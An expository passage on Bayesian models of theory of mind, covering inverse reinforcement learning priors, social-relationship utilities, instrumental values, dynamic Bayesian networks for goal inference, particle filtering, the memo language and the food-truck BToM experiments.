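Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the agent's beliefs against recorded events instead of the observer's opinion. Their method works from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and estimates both the reward function and $\hat{T}$, the agent's own model of what its actions lead to. The prior on that model is

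$$P(\hat{T}) \propto \prod_{i} \hat{T}(s_i, a_i, s'_i)^{\lambda}$$

with one factor for each recorded step from state $s_i$ by action $a_i$ to state $s'_i$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent may believe anything. A large $\lambda$ means that its model must have given high probability to what actually happened. The prior is an unusual one, since it uses the outcomes in the same recordings that supply the behaviour.

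Without this prior, high rewards and false optimism are hard to tell apart. Suppose the woman keeps walking to a café that turns out to be open on only 2 of 10 visits. She may know the odds and value the coffee at 10, or she may value it at 2.5 and think the café is open 80% of the time. Either way the trip has an expected reward of 2, so she behaves the same. The accurate belief gives the ten outcomes a probability 4,096 times as high as the optimistic one does. With $\lambda = 1$, the prior therefore favours the first explanation by 4,096 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the ratio is only 2.3 to 1, and with $\lambda = 0$ the prior favours neither. Wei and colleagues claim only that their prior eases the ambiguity "to some extent", which seems right, because the strength of the preference depends on $\lambda$, which the modeller chooses.

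A high value is reasonable for a regular but wrong for a tourist who has trusted an old guidebook. The method would then have to attribute the tourist's wasted trips to an extremely strong preference for that café's coffee.

Wei and colleagues aimed for good performance rather than a model of human observers. On simulated robots, their algorithms outperformed the best earlier methods that learn from recorded data alone. They found that a strong belief in the expert's accuracy also makes the learned behaviour cautious. The prior keeps $\hat{T}$ close to the recorded transitions, but where there are no recordings, the fitting procedure can assign bad outcomes, which the learner then plans to avoid. The prior doesn't make $\hat{T}$ more accurate there, so it is little help to an observer inferring what the agent believes about places it has never been.

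### Rewards that depend on someone else

People's desires are often about other people. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled this by making one agent's reward depend on how well things are going for another. In its simplest form,

$$R_1(s) = \rho\,V_2(s)$$

where $V_2(s)$ is the value of state $s$ to the second agent, given its goal. A positive $\rho$ makes the first agent a helper and a negative $\rho$ makes it a hinderer.

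Suppose a crate forces a man into a detour that lowers his utility by 4, and a woman can move it at a loss of 2 to her own. If $\rho = 1$, moving the crate raises her total utility by $4 - 2 = 2$, and at $\beta = 1$ she does it with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.12 if she is indifferent to him ($\rho = 0$) and 0.002 if $\rho = -1$. An observer who started with equal odds on all three and saw her move the crate would be 88% sure that she was helping. With a flat prior, the observer would have to explain the move by a separate desire for the crate to be somewhere else, which would not help predict what she does tomorrow. With $\rho$ in the model, the observer expects her to clear whatever path he needs next. Ullman and colleagues found that their account fit people's judgements better than one based on perceptual cues. The helper has to work out what the other agent wants, so the observer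 has to reason about her reasoning.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, argue that caring about someone's welfare is only part of a relationship. Coworkers may be strongly invested in each other's success and still not want to eat from the same burrito. Their model puts the relationship among the costs of acting, alongside distance and walls. It treats the pair as a single agent and gives each joint action $a$ the utility

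$$U(a) = w_v\,d\,g(a) - w_e\,\text{effort}(a) - w_d\,\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^k$$

Here $d$ is how much the pair want the outcome and $g(a)$ is how far the action achieves it. The risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, for example through saliva. $I$ runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for an intimate one, and $k$ controls how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. The weights $w$ set the relative importance of the three terms.

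A example with made-up numbers shows how the terms interact. Two people can leave the food truck (utility 0), fetch a knife and cut the burrito, or both bite from it. Eating adds 3 to utility, and biting subtracts 4 for strangers and nothing for lovers. If the knife is nearby and fetching it reduces utility by 1, strangers bite with probability 0.04 and lovers with probability 0.71, so biting favours the intimate relationship by 17 to 1. If the knife is far away and fetching it reduces utility by 3, the ratio drops to 6 to 1, so biting is weaker evidence of intimacy when the polite option is more trouble.

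Chen and colleagues tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 American adults. Participants read short stories in which two people declined to share food, shared it carefully with more effort, or shared it intimately. In some experiments, the story described the relationship at one of four levels, from maximally formal to maximally intimate, and participants judged how much the pair wanted the food. In others, the story described how much the pair wanted the food, and participants judged the relationship. Four of the six experiments also asked about the physical situation, such as whether there was a knife nearby. Participants gave ratings before and after learning what the pair did, and the model had to predict the change in ratings.

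A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated the pair's alternative actions for each story, usually two to four, and scored each action for effort, risk and how well it achieved the goal. The planning model then used those scores for inference. For each story, Chen and colleagues fitted the planning model to the other fifteen stories.

| Stories | Participants | Correlation with people's changes in rating | Ceiling |
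|---|---|---|---|
| Food, relationship given | 718 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Food, desire given | 359 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Touch, privacy and shared space, both designs | 477 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

The ceiling for the model's correlation with participants' judgments is how well one half of the participants predicted the other half. Utility weights fitted only to the food stories gave a correlation of 0.977 on the stories about hairbrushes, sleeping bags and confided secrets. Without the discomfort term, the model reduces to standard inverse planning, and it gave nearly the same answer whatever the relationship. A model with only the discomfort term inferred intimacy from biting, but did not infer less of it when the knife was far away.

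As in the maze experiments, these are correlations between averages and don't show how any one person reasons. The reported fits also include an adjustment that Chen and colleagues added after looking at the errors of the preregistered version. Participants read an explanation of formal and intimate relationships before they began, which may have drawn their attention to the dimension in the model.

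The bigger gap is that neither of the two simpler models in the comparison includes concern for the other person's welfare, so the experiments don't show that intimacy explains anything that a parameter like $\rho$ in *Help or Hinder* could not. Friends tend to have both intimacy and concern for each other's welfare. Chen and colleagues recognise this, and say that their model could be used to test the two explanations against each other.

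Their model also starts with a uniform prior over whatever it infers, so it cannot capture how the certainty of a prior affects the size of an update. In the coffee example, the same single choice moved one observer to 0.92 and another to 0.52 because their priors differed in certainty. The model does have two levels, since the rule that intimacy lowers discomfort works like population-level knowledge and $I$ is specific to the pair. But it does not carry over what it infers about a pair from one meal to the next.

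### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

These priors all relate desires across days or people. Desires are also related within one person, because people want many things only as a means to other things. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that this makes it possible to infer values a person has never acted on. He is concerned with AI systems that learn human values from behaviour, which covers only a small part of what anyone cares about. For example, he has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would rather not have one there. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same.

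His explanation is that he knows what a scorpion would do to things the cousin surely values, such as health. In general, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big]\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

The second line rearranges his definition, and the probabilities represent the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −100 to having flu and 0 to not having it, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. Being vaccinated is then worth 20 to her. If she thinks she is already immune, it is worth nothing. An observer who knows that she wants to avoid flu and trusts the vaccine can predict that she will get vaccinated. Seeing her get vaccinated can also lead an observer to infer that she wants to avoid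 flu.

On longer chains, the formula needs a correction because it scores each outcome against the other and so counts the difference between them twice. Suppose Miriam minds flu only because it would certainly make her miss a concert worth 100. Applied to both outcomes, the formula gives $V(\text{no flu}) = 100$ and $V(\text{flu}) = -100$, a gap of 200. The vaccine raises her chance of hearing the concert by 0.2, so the formula values it at 40 when it is worth only 20. Fixing the value of flu at zero as a baseline removes the double counting, and the argument still holds.

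The scorpion example is weaker than it looks. Nearly everybody avoids scorpions, so a prior learned from the population predicts the cousin's attitude without any chain of reasons. De Font-Reaulx replies, with good reason, that population statistics are not enough when an outcome has no precedent or depends on personal circumstances. For example, how coffee drinkers behave in general reveals little about what one regular will do when her favourite barista leaves, but an observer who knows that she went to see the barista can predict that she will stop going.

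However, the inference depends on the person's beliefs. It works for scorpions because the observer can assume the cousin knows they sting, which is the shared-belief prior again. With vaccines, two people can dread flu equally but disagree about the shot because they disagree about what it does. Working backwards is also uncertain, since Miriam may be vaccinated because her employer requires it or to protect her grandmother. Observers then need Bayes' rule and a prior over reasons, just as they do for actions.

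de Font-Reaulx blames IRL's utility functions for hiding this structure. An IRL system that sees Miriam get the shot may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and will then have no route to the conclusion that she fears flu. This is a real risk when flu is missing from the model's states. When it is included, an MDP already separates reward from long-run value, and the transition probabilities say which states lead to which. In the maze experiments no observer concluded that the agent enjoyed each square it crossed. He accepts that model-based reinforcement learning has the basic tools, and his complaint is that value-learning methods have not used them to relate one value to another.

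He goes further and denies that human values are irreducibly complex. His argument supports only the narrower claim that instrumental structure reduces the number of values an observer has to learn separately. It doesn't show how many intrinsic values remain. His own list of things that people care about includes the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. Someone may want Liverpool to score for its own sake, and the observer then has to learn this from her behaviour or from knowing where she grew up.

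## Dynamic Bayesian networks for mental states that change

A preference for one café can last for years, but beliefs and goals can change within a single walk. Suppose a woman reaches the café, reads a notice saying that it has moved, and turns round. She wants coffee as much as before, and only her belief about where to get it has changed. An observer who tracks only her goal would have to conclude that her goal had changed or that she had made a mistake.

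A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) tracks several such variables at once. In an ordinary Bayesian network, each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A DBN repeats one small network, called a time slice, at every step and adds arrows from each slice to the next.

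### The five variables in a slice

| Variable | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| World state $s_t$ | Where the agent, the walls and the cafés are | $s_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$ |
| Percept $o_t$ | What the agent can see | $s_t$ |
| Belief $b_t$ | The probabilities the agent assigns to states of the world | $b_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$, $o_t$ |
| Goal $g_t$ | The outcome the agent is pursuing | $g_{t-1}$ |
| Action $a_t$ | The agent's next step | $b_t$, $g_t$ |

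The joint probability of everything that happens over $T$ steps is the product of one factor per node:

$$P(s,o,b,g,a) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,P(o_t \mid s_t)\,P(b_t \mid b_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,P(g_t \mid g_{t-1})\,P(a_t \mid b_t,g_t)$$

The first slice has no predecessor, so the modeller supplies starting probabilities for it. If every variable had two values, a five-step walk would have more than 33 million possible histories. The factorised form needs 24 numbers to assign a probability to each history, and the same 24 work for a walk of any length.

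Missing arrows express many of the network's psychological assumptions. No arrow runs directly from the world state to the action, so the agent acts on what it believes, whether or not it is true. There is also no arrow from the goal to the belief, which rules out wishful thinking. A modeller would have to add such an arrow if they suspected that people believe a café is open because they want coffee. In their 2009 experiments on changing goals, Baker and colleagues dropped the percept and the belief by assuming that the agent sees everything. Their later food-truck model restores both.

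This network is the observer's model of the agent, whereas an MDP describes the agent's own choice problem. The two are easy to confuse, partly because textbooks draw MDPs as repeating graphs too, but the DBN has no node for reward. To fill in the DBN's action table $P(a_t \mid b_t, g_t)$, the modeller solves the agent's MDP (or POMDP, if the agent can't see everything) once for each goal and puts the resulting utilities through the softmax rule. The agent knows its own goal, so its MDP takes the goal as given, while the observer has to infer it.

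### Filtering, smoothing and prediction

While the woman is still walking, an observer may want to know where she is heading now, where she was heading a minute ago, or what she will do next. Filtering infers the present mental state from the evidence so far, and smoothing also uses later evidence to infer a past one. Prediction runs the network past the last observation.

All three are easiest to derive when only the goal is hidden. Let $a_{1:t}$ stand for the actions up to step $t$, and leave out the agent's position, which the observer can see. Bayes' rule for the newest action gives

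$$P(g_t \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(a_t \mid g_t, a_{1:t-1})\,P(g_t \mid a_{1:t-1})$$

Once the goal and the position are known, earlier actions have no further bearing on $a_t$, so the first factor shrinks to $P(a_t \mid g_t)$. The second factor is what the observer expected before seeing the step. It comes from the previous goal and the chance of a switch, summed over the possible previous goals:

$$P(g_t \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(a_t \mid g_t)\sum_{g_{t-1}} P(g_t \mid g_{t-1})\,P(g_{t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1})$$

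The last term is the filtering result from the previous step, so an observer who only wants to know the current goal can keep that distribution and discard the record of the path.

To predict the next action, the observer averages over goals as before, but first allows for a switch:

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{g_{t+1}} P(a_{t+1} \mid g_{t+1})\,P(g_{t+1} \mid a_{1:t})$$

For smoothing, the observer multiplies the filtering result for the earlier step $k$ by the probability of everything that came afterwards:

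$$P(g_k \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(g_k \mid a_{1:k})\,m_k(g_k), \qquad m_k(g_k) = \sum_{g_{k+1}} P(g_{k+1} \mid g_k)\,P(a_{k+1} \mid g_{k+1})\,m_{k+1}(g_{k+1})$$

Here $m_k(g_k)$ is the probability of the later actions if the goal at step $k$ was $g_k$. The calculation starts at the last step, where $m_T = 1$, and works backwards.

Suppose an agent has two possible goals, A and B, equally likely at the start. At each step it moves toward its current goal with probability 0.8, and between steps the goal switches with probability 0.25. (This switching probability corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$ in the changing-goal prior of Baker and colleagues.) The agent takes two steps toward A and then two toward B.

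The first step puts A at 0.80. Before the second, the observer allows for a switch, which lowers A to $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$. The second step toward A then raises it to

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.8}{0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.2} = 0.88$$

The third step, toward B, lowers the probability of A to 0.36, and after the fourth, also toward B, the filter gives B a probability of 0.84. A fixed-goal model gives B only 0.50, because the two steps toward A and the two toward B cancel out.

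To smooth the second step, the observer needs the probability of the two later steps toward B under each possible goal. It is 0.1825 if the goal at step two was A and 0.4075 if it was B. Weighting these by the filtering result gives

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.1825}{0.88 \times 0.1825 + 0.12 \times 0.4075} = 0.77$$

| Step | Direction | A, by filtering | A, by smoothing | A, fixed goal, evidence so far |
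|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toward A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 2 | toward A | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 3 | toward B | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 4 | toward B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Later evidence lowers the probability that the agent wanted A at step two, because goals tend to last. An agent who wanted B at step three may already have wanted it at step two and stepped the wrong way. Smoothing estimates the goal at each step separately and doesn't give the probability of a whole history. The most likely history, in which the agent wanted A, A, B and B in turn, has a probability of only 0.47. The probability that the goal changed at some point is 0.82.

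The fifth step is toward B with probability 0.60, and the sixth with probability 0.55. Predictions move back toward even odds as the chances to switch accumulate.

The switching rate controls how fast the observer forgets earlier steps. After the same four steps, the observer would give B a probability of 0.69 with a rate of 0.05, and 0.80 with a rate of 0.5, which is equivalent to the motion heuristic. The probability is higher with a rate of 0.25 than with either of these because the observer discounts the steps toward A but still adds up the two toward B.

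### Goals that end for a reason

A constant switching rate is a crude account of why people change direction. It makes the woman as likely to give up on the mailbox when she is one step away as when she sets out, and it treats the moment she posts her letter like any other. Computer scientists studying plan recognition, which means working out someone's plan from their actions, had a better account before psychologists took up these models. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, built a DBN with a hierarchy of policies to track people around a building from unreliable camera data.

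The policy at the top of the hierarchy might be to leave the building by the west entrance. It selects a policy for leaving the current wing, which selects one for leaving the current room by a particular door, which selects individual steps. For each level, every time slice contains the current policy and a yes-or-no variable for whether that policy ends now. A policy can end only if the one below it has just ended. Until then it carries over unchanged from slice to slice, and when it ends, the policy above selects a replacement based on where the person is.

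A policy for leaving a room therefore ends when the person steps out, even if they use the wrong door. Bui and colleagues point out that a policy can end in success or failure, and their model treats the two alike. The maze experiments lacked a prior that allows for both errands and changes of mind, and this model partly provides one.

Bui and colleagues deliberately left rewards out of the model so that it could track behaviour that isn't optimal, but this means the modeller has to specify every policy in advance. The observer learns which policy someone is following but not the rewards that make it worth following, so this is not inverse reinforcement learning. The model also has no belief node. It assumes that people choose their lower-level policies from the current state alone and pursue one top-level policy at a time, so it can't represent someone who interleaves two plans.

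The system ran on live video from six cameras covering a corridor, a laboratory and two offices. When one person stopped beside a Linux server, "using the server" and "passing through" were equally probable at first, but "using the server" became more probable the longer he stood there. While he was in the laboratory, the probability that he would leave by the left entrance hardly changed, because the model had only one policy for the whole laboratory and so nothing he did there could be evidence about his exit. These tracks from two people demonstrate the method but do not test its accuracy.

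Verma and Rao (2005), in *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, treated planning as inference in a DBN. They set the first state and the desired last state as if they were observations, then inferred the actions in between. Their *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* used a similar network to infer another agent's goal. The network has the states and actions of an MDP graph, plus a goal, an observation, and a "reached" variable that is 1 when the agent is at its goal.

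Their inspiration was an experiment in which 18-month-old infants watched an adult try and fail to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, then pulled it apart themselves. In the simulated version, a learner explores a 7-by-7 maze until it has a policy for each possible goal. It then watches a teacher and uses its own policies to interpret the teacher's moves, assuming that the teacher would act as it would. When one teacher took a detour and stopped short of the goal, the learner inferred which of three goals the teacher was after and went there without the detour.

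Their network also handles missing observations. When the teacher is out of sight, the learner applies the transition rules without weighting the result by an observed action. In the two-goal example, an observer who missed the third step would assign goal B a probability of 0.73 after the fourth, while one who saw every step would assign it 0.84.

Verma and Rao warned that a human or a humanoid robot, which can move in far more ways, might need an enormous number of learning trials. Their group directly influenced later psychology through Chris Baker, who worked in Rao's laboratory as an undergraduate. Baker's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012) credits the laboratory's research on imitation with a lasting effect on his own.

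### When the table gets too large

With two goals, the filter stores two numbers. In general it stores one for every combination of values of the hidden variables, so ten yes-or-no variables need 1,024 numbers and twenty need more than a million. The update takes even more computation because any previous combination might lead to any new one, which makes more than a trillion pairs for twenty variables. In the building model, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of levels in the hierarchy.

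Summing over the past makes the variables dependent on one another in the observer's estimate, which can reduce the benefit of a factorisation in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Suppose an observer starts with independent views about whether the woman wants coffee or tea and about which shop she thinks is to the west. She then walks west. Either she wants coffee and thinks the café is there, or she wants tea and thinks the tea shop is there. Learning her goal would now reveal her belief, so the observer can no longer store the two separately.

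A particle filter reduces computation by tracking only a sample of the combinations. Each particle is one complete guess, such as "she wants tea and thinks the tea shop is to the west". At every step, the filter uses the network's tables to draw a new value for each variable in each particle, then weights the particle by the probability of the observed action given that guess. It then draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights. The share of particles that contain a goal estimates the probability of that goal.

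With 1,000 particles in the two-goal example, about 800 hold goal A after the first step. Before the second step, about 200 of these switch to B and about 50 of the other 200 switch to A. This leaves about 650 holding A, in line with the exact probability of 0.65. After the second step toward A, about 880 hold A.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many particles. Bui and colleagues reduced it further by sampling fewer variables. They noticed that if the observer knew the person's exact path and when each policy ended, the remaining uncertainty about the policies would form a simple chain, which takes little computation to handle exactly. Their filter samples only the path and the endings, then calculates the probabilities of the policies for each sample, a method called Rao-Blackwellisation.

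In a simulated building with eight rooms, the method's estimates had an error of about $0.055/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ samples, against $0.26/\sqrt{N}$ for a filter that sampled every variable. Each sample takes longer to process, but after allowing for that, the method was still about eight times as efficient in the simulation and about five times as efficient on the camera data. The number of variables it samples does not depend on how many levels the hierarchy has.

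Particle filters can fail when the right hypothesis is improbable at first. If a goal has a prior probability of 0.01, a set of 100 particles has a 37% chance of starting without it. No amount of evidence will then recover the goal unless the model lets goals switch, in which case a particle may still reach it later. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a later algorithm for agents whose plans can fail, uses particles that contain a partial plan as well as a goal.

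### An agent who makes inferences about another agent

In the crate example from *Help or Hinder*, a single network can describe the woman's choice if she knows where the man is going. If she has to infer his destination from his steps, her action depends on the result of her own filtering, so the observer has to model that filtering to interpret what she does.

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that a single Bayesian network cannot express a model like this. A network can represent what Alice thinks about the world but not what Alice thinks Bob thinks, because the observer performs inference on the network from outside, and its nodes cannot contain a second inference. A grammar that generates networks with different numbers of agents and beliefs has the same limitation, since each network it generates is still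 an ordinary one.

In their example, Ali chooses a bar after work, and he likes good bars that are close to his workplace. Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know where he works. Suppose Ali works at either City Hall or the hospital, and there are two equally good bars, the Tavern and the Crown. From City Hall, the Tavern is at distance 1 and the Crown at distance 3; from the hospital, the distances are reversed. Ali's utility is the quality of the bar minus the distance, so with $\beta = 1$ he goes to the nearer bar with probability 0.88.

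On the first evening, Zoe thinks Ali's two possible workplaces are equally likely. She expects to find him at each bar with probability 0.5, so she picks one at random. If she goes to the Tavern and he is there, the probability that he works at City Hall rises to 0.88 by Bayes' rule.

On the second evening she expects him at the Tavern with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.79$. Meeting him is worth 10 to her, so her expected utility is 7.9 for the Tavern and 2.1 for the Crown, and she chooses the Tavern with probability 0.997. To predict that choice, an observer has to reproduce Zoe's inference about Ali. If Ali actually works at the hospital and went to the Tavern on a whim, the chance that they meet again is only 0.12, but Zoe still estimates it at about 0.79, so the model has to keep both numbers.

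A modeller could calculate Zoe's inference separately and copy the results into the table for her choice. DBNs already do something similar, since the table for $b_t$ contains the results of the agent's own reasoning about the world. The network would then give the right answers, but the reasoning behind them would be outside the network, and the modeller would have to recalculate the table whenever Zoe's assumptions about Ali changed. If Ali were also trying to guess where Zoe would go, calculating Zoe's inference would require calculating Ali's as well.

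Probabilistic programming languages can express inference within inference, because a program can call another program that does its own inference. But they also make it easy to write a model that is subtly wrong. WebPPL, one such language, works with random variables and does not track whose choice each variable represents. A modeller might naturally express Zoe's wish to meet Ali by having WebPPL choose Ali's bar, then Zoe's, and then favour outcomes in which they meet. But this also changes the probability of where Ali went, as though her wish had influenced his choice. With the numbers above, the program would give the chance of meeting on the first evening as 0.99995 instead of 0.5. Chandra and colleagues report that experienced programmers often make this kind of mistake.

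They use memo, a language that Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed for models of theory of mind in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*. Every choice in memo belongs to a named agent. A `chooses` statement gives an agent's options and their probabilities. A `thinks` statement contains its own model, so Zoe's model of Ali is separate from the real Ali, and a modeller can nest these statements to any depth. An `observes` statement updates the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the bar example, the modeller writes Ali's unknown workplace and his choice of bar inside Zoe's `thinks`, has Zoe choose by expected utility, and then has her observe that they met.

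If the modeller forgets the expectation and lets Zoe's utility depend directly on where Ali is, memo rejects the program, because Zoe doesn't know where Ali is. Chandra and colleagues consider memo a theory of mind as well as a tool because it rejects such programs. A general-purpose language could run the same correct models, but it would also run models in which agents act on information they don't have.

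Multi-agent planning frameworks can also model reasoning about other agents. One of these is the interactive POMDP, in which an agent has beliefs about other agents' beliefs. It can represent almost any such situation, but solving one is often intractable. A modeller who writes in memo can limit the nesting to what the situation needs.

For a long time, researchers studied change over time and nested reasoning separately. Baker and colleagues modelled a single agent moving through a maze, while Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled agents reasoning about one another without following them step by step. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (2018) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to combine the two.

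The combination takes a lot of computation. memo enumerates every possibility exactly, using operations on large arrays that graphics processors can run in parallel. Its developers report that models have run 3,000 times faster or more and that programs have shrunk to a third of their length, but these are their own figures, for models they considered suitable. In an early version of the documentation, they direct anyone who needs a particle filter to another language, Gen. They also warn that memo can handle only a finite list of hypotheses, so a modeller whose grammar generates infinitely many must cut the list off, for example after the million shortest.

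## Inferring beliefs, desires and perceptions together

A dynamic Bayesian network can have nodes for what an agent sees and believes, but the modeller still has to specify their conditional probabilities: what the agent can see from each place, how an observation changes its beliefs, and what it will do next given its beliefs and desires. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent may not know the current state, provides all of these. An observer can invert the POMDP to infer the agent's beliefs, desires and percepts jointly from its movements.

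Inferring beliefs and desires separately doesn't work well, because a strong desire can explain the same action as a confident belief. In 2011, Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave the example of Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost certain it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. The second explanation becomes more plausible if he arrives at midnight on a Saturday. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the drop box.

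### From sight to belief to action

A POMDP extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent plans from its belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world.

Baker and colleagues built their 2017 model around a student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and on some days one spot stays empty. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The student always knows his own position $x$, so he is uncertain only about the arrangement of the trucks, $y$.

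The Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) model first calculates the isovist for each position, which is the area with an unobstructed line of sight from there. It assumes that the agent notices everything inside that area. The 2011 version instead allowed a small probability, 0.1 in the best fit, that the agent would fail to notice something in plain view.

Each observation $o_t$ then changes his belief by Bayes' rule:

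$$b_t(y) \propto P(o_t \mid x_t, y)\,b_{t-1}(y)$$

Suppose he initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the Mexican truck being in the far spot, 0.1 to the Lebanese truck being there, and 0.1 to the spot being empty. While the building blocks his view, what he sees is equally likely whatever is behind it, so his belief stays the same. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, its probability goes to 1 and the other two go to 0.

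Each step reduces the agent's utility by 1, and eating at a truck gives a reward that depends on how much he wants that food. Planning in a POMDP accounts for what the agent may learn on the way, so walking to the corner of the building can be worthwhile even though there is no food there. From the corner he can see the far spot and then choose the better of two trucks. The softmax rule turns the expected utilities of his options into probabilities, as before.

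### Running the model backwards

For a single action $a$, the observer's inference is

$$P(b_0,b_1,d,o,s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1,d)\;P(b_1 \mid o,b_0)\;P(o \mid s)\;P(b_0,d,s)$$

The left side is the probability of a complete explanation. The explanation consists of the student's initial belief $b_0$, his belief $b_1$ after looking, his desire $d$, his percept $o$ and the situation $s$, which includes the trucks and his own position.

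The last factor, $P(b_0,d,s)$, is the prior. In BToM, all combinations of initial beliefs and desires are roughly equally likely. In the 2011 version, each truck could have any of seven reward values between −20 and 100, which gives 343 possible desires. The observer pairs each desire with every initial belief on a similar grid. The prior doesn't favour beliefs that resemble the observer's own, so an observer who can see that the Mexican truck is absent is just as ready to suppose that the student expects it to be there as that the student doesn't.

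The isovist determines $P(o \mid s)$, the probability of the percept in that situation. $P(b_1 \mid o,b_0)$ is 1 for the belief that Bayes' rule produces and 0 for every other belief, so a student who has seen the Lebanese truck cannot still expect the Mexican one. $P(a \mid b_1,d)$ is the softmax probability of the action. The observer gets the probability of a desire alone by adding the probabilities of all the explanations that contain it.

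Over a whole walk, the model updates the student's belief at every step while their desire stays fixed. It can also infer their initial belief from the complete path, which is an example of smoothing.

### The student who turned back

In the main example, the student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what the observer can infer from this.

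Let the three trucks be worth 20, 10 and 0 to him, in an order the observer doesn't know. He starts with a probability of 0.8 on one possibility for the far spot and 0.1 on each of the others, and the observer doesn't know which one he favours. This gives six orders and three beliefs, or 18 equally likely hypotheses. The student is standing beside the Korean truck. The corner is two steps further on, and each truck is two steps from the corner, so going to look costs him four extra steps whichever truck he chooses afterwards. Compared with eating at once, walking on has an expected gain of

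$$\Delta = \sum_y b(y)\,\max(0,\,u_y - u_K) - 4$$

where $u_y$ is the value of the truck in the far spot, if there is one, and $u_K$ is the value of the Korean truck.

Suppose he likes Mexican food best and Korean second. If he believes the Mexican truck is there with probability 0.8, his gain from walking on is $0.8 \times 10 - 4 = 4$, and with $\beta = 1$ he walks on with probability 0.98. If he has the same tastes but believes the Mexican truck is there with probability only 0.1, the gain is $0.1 \times 10 - 4 = -3$, and he walks on with probability 0.05. If the Korean truck is his favourite, he walks on with probability 0.02.

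After the student walks past the Korean truck, the observer gives the Mexican and Lebanese trucks a probability of 0.49 each of being his favourite, and the Korean truck 0.02. The student then sees the Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. A student who preferred Lebanese food to Korean would do this with a probability below 0.0001, which rules out nearly every hypothesis in which the Lebanese truck is his favourite. The observer now gives the Mexican truck a probability of 0.91 of being his favourite, although it isn't on campus, and a probability of 0.86 that he set out expecting to find it. If the far spot had been empty, the Mexican and Lebanese trucks would have stayed at 0.49 each, because he would have had to return to the Korean truck whichever of the two he preferred.

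We can't tell how wrong his belief was without knowing how much he wanted the food. If the Mexican truck is worth 20 to him, looking is worthwhile whenever he thinks the probability that it's there is above 0.4. That threshold rises to 0.8 if the truck is worth 15 and falls to 0.13 if it is worth 40. As with Harold, the same behavior has more than one explanation. A student who turns back may have been wrong about where the truck was, or he may have known that it was unlikely to be there and looked anyway.

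### Seventy-three walks across campus

Baker and colleagues showed animations of such walks to 16 people from MIT's subject pool and shaded the area the student couldn't see. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had expected each possibility for the far spot before he set off. The 73 scenarios in the analysis differed in which trucks were present, the shape of the building, where he started and which way he went. Some animations stopped at the corner, before he had chosen a truck.

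The researchers compared BToM with three simpler models. In the first, the student always knows where the trucks are, so he cannot have a false belief. In the second, the student doesn't mind how far he walks. The third is a motion heuristic, which ignores mental states and predicts the ratings from whether the student moved towards each truck or towards an alternative. The scores are correlations with people's average ratings, on scenarios they had not used to fit the model.

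| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No action costs | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The made-up example helps explain the failures in the second and third rows. An observer who assumes that the student knew about the Lebanese truck all along has to treat his detour as a mistake. The probability that he likes Mexican food best then stays at 0.33, and the Korean truck becomes the likely favourite at 0.67. A detour is evidence of what someone believed largely because it takes effort. If walking takes no effort, the probability that the student likes Mexican food best still rises to 0.45, but the probability that he expected to find the Mexican truck rises only from 0.33 to 0.37, because he needs little reason to look.

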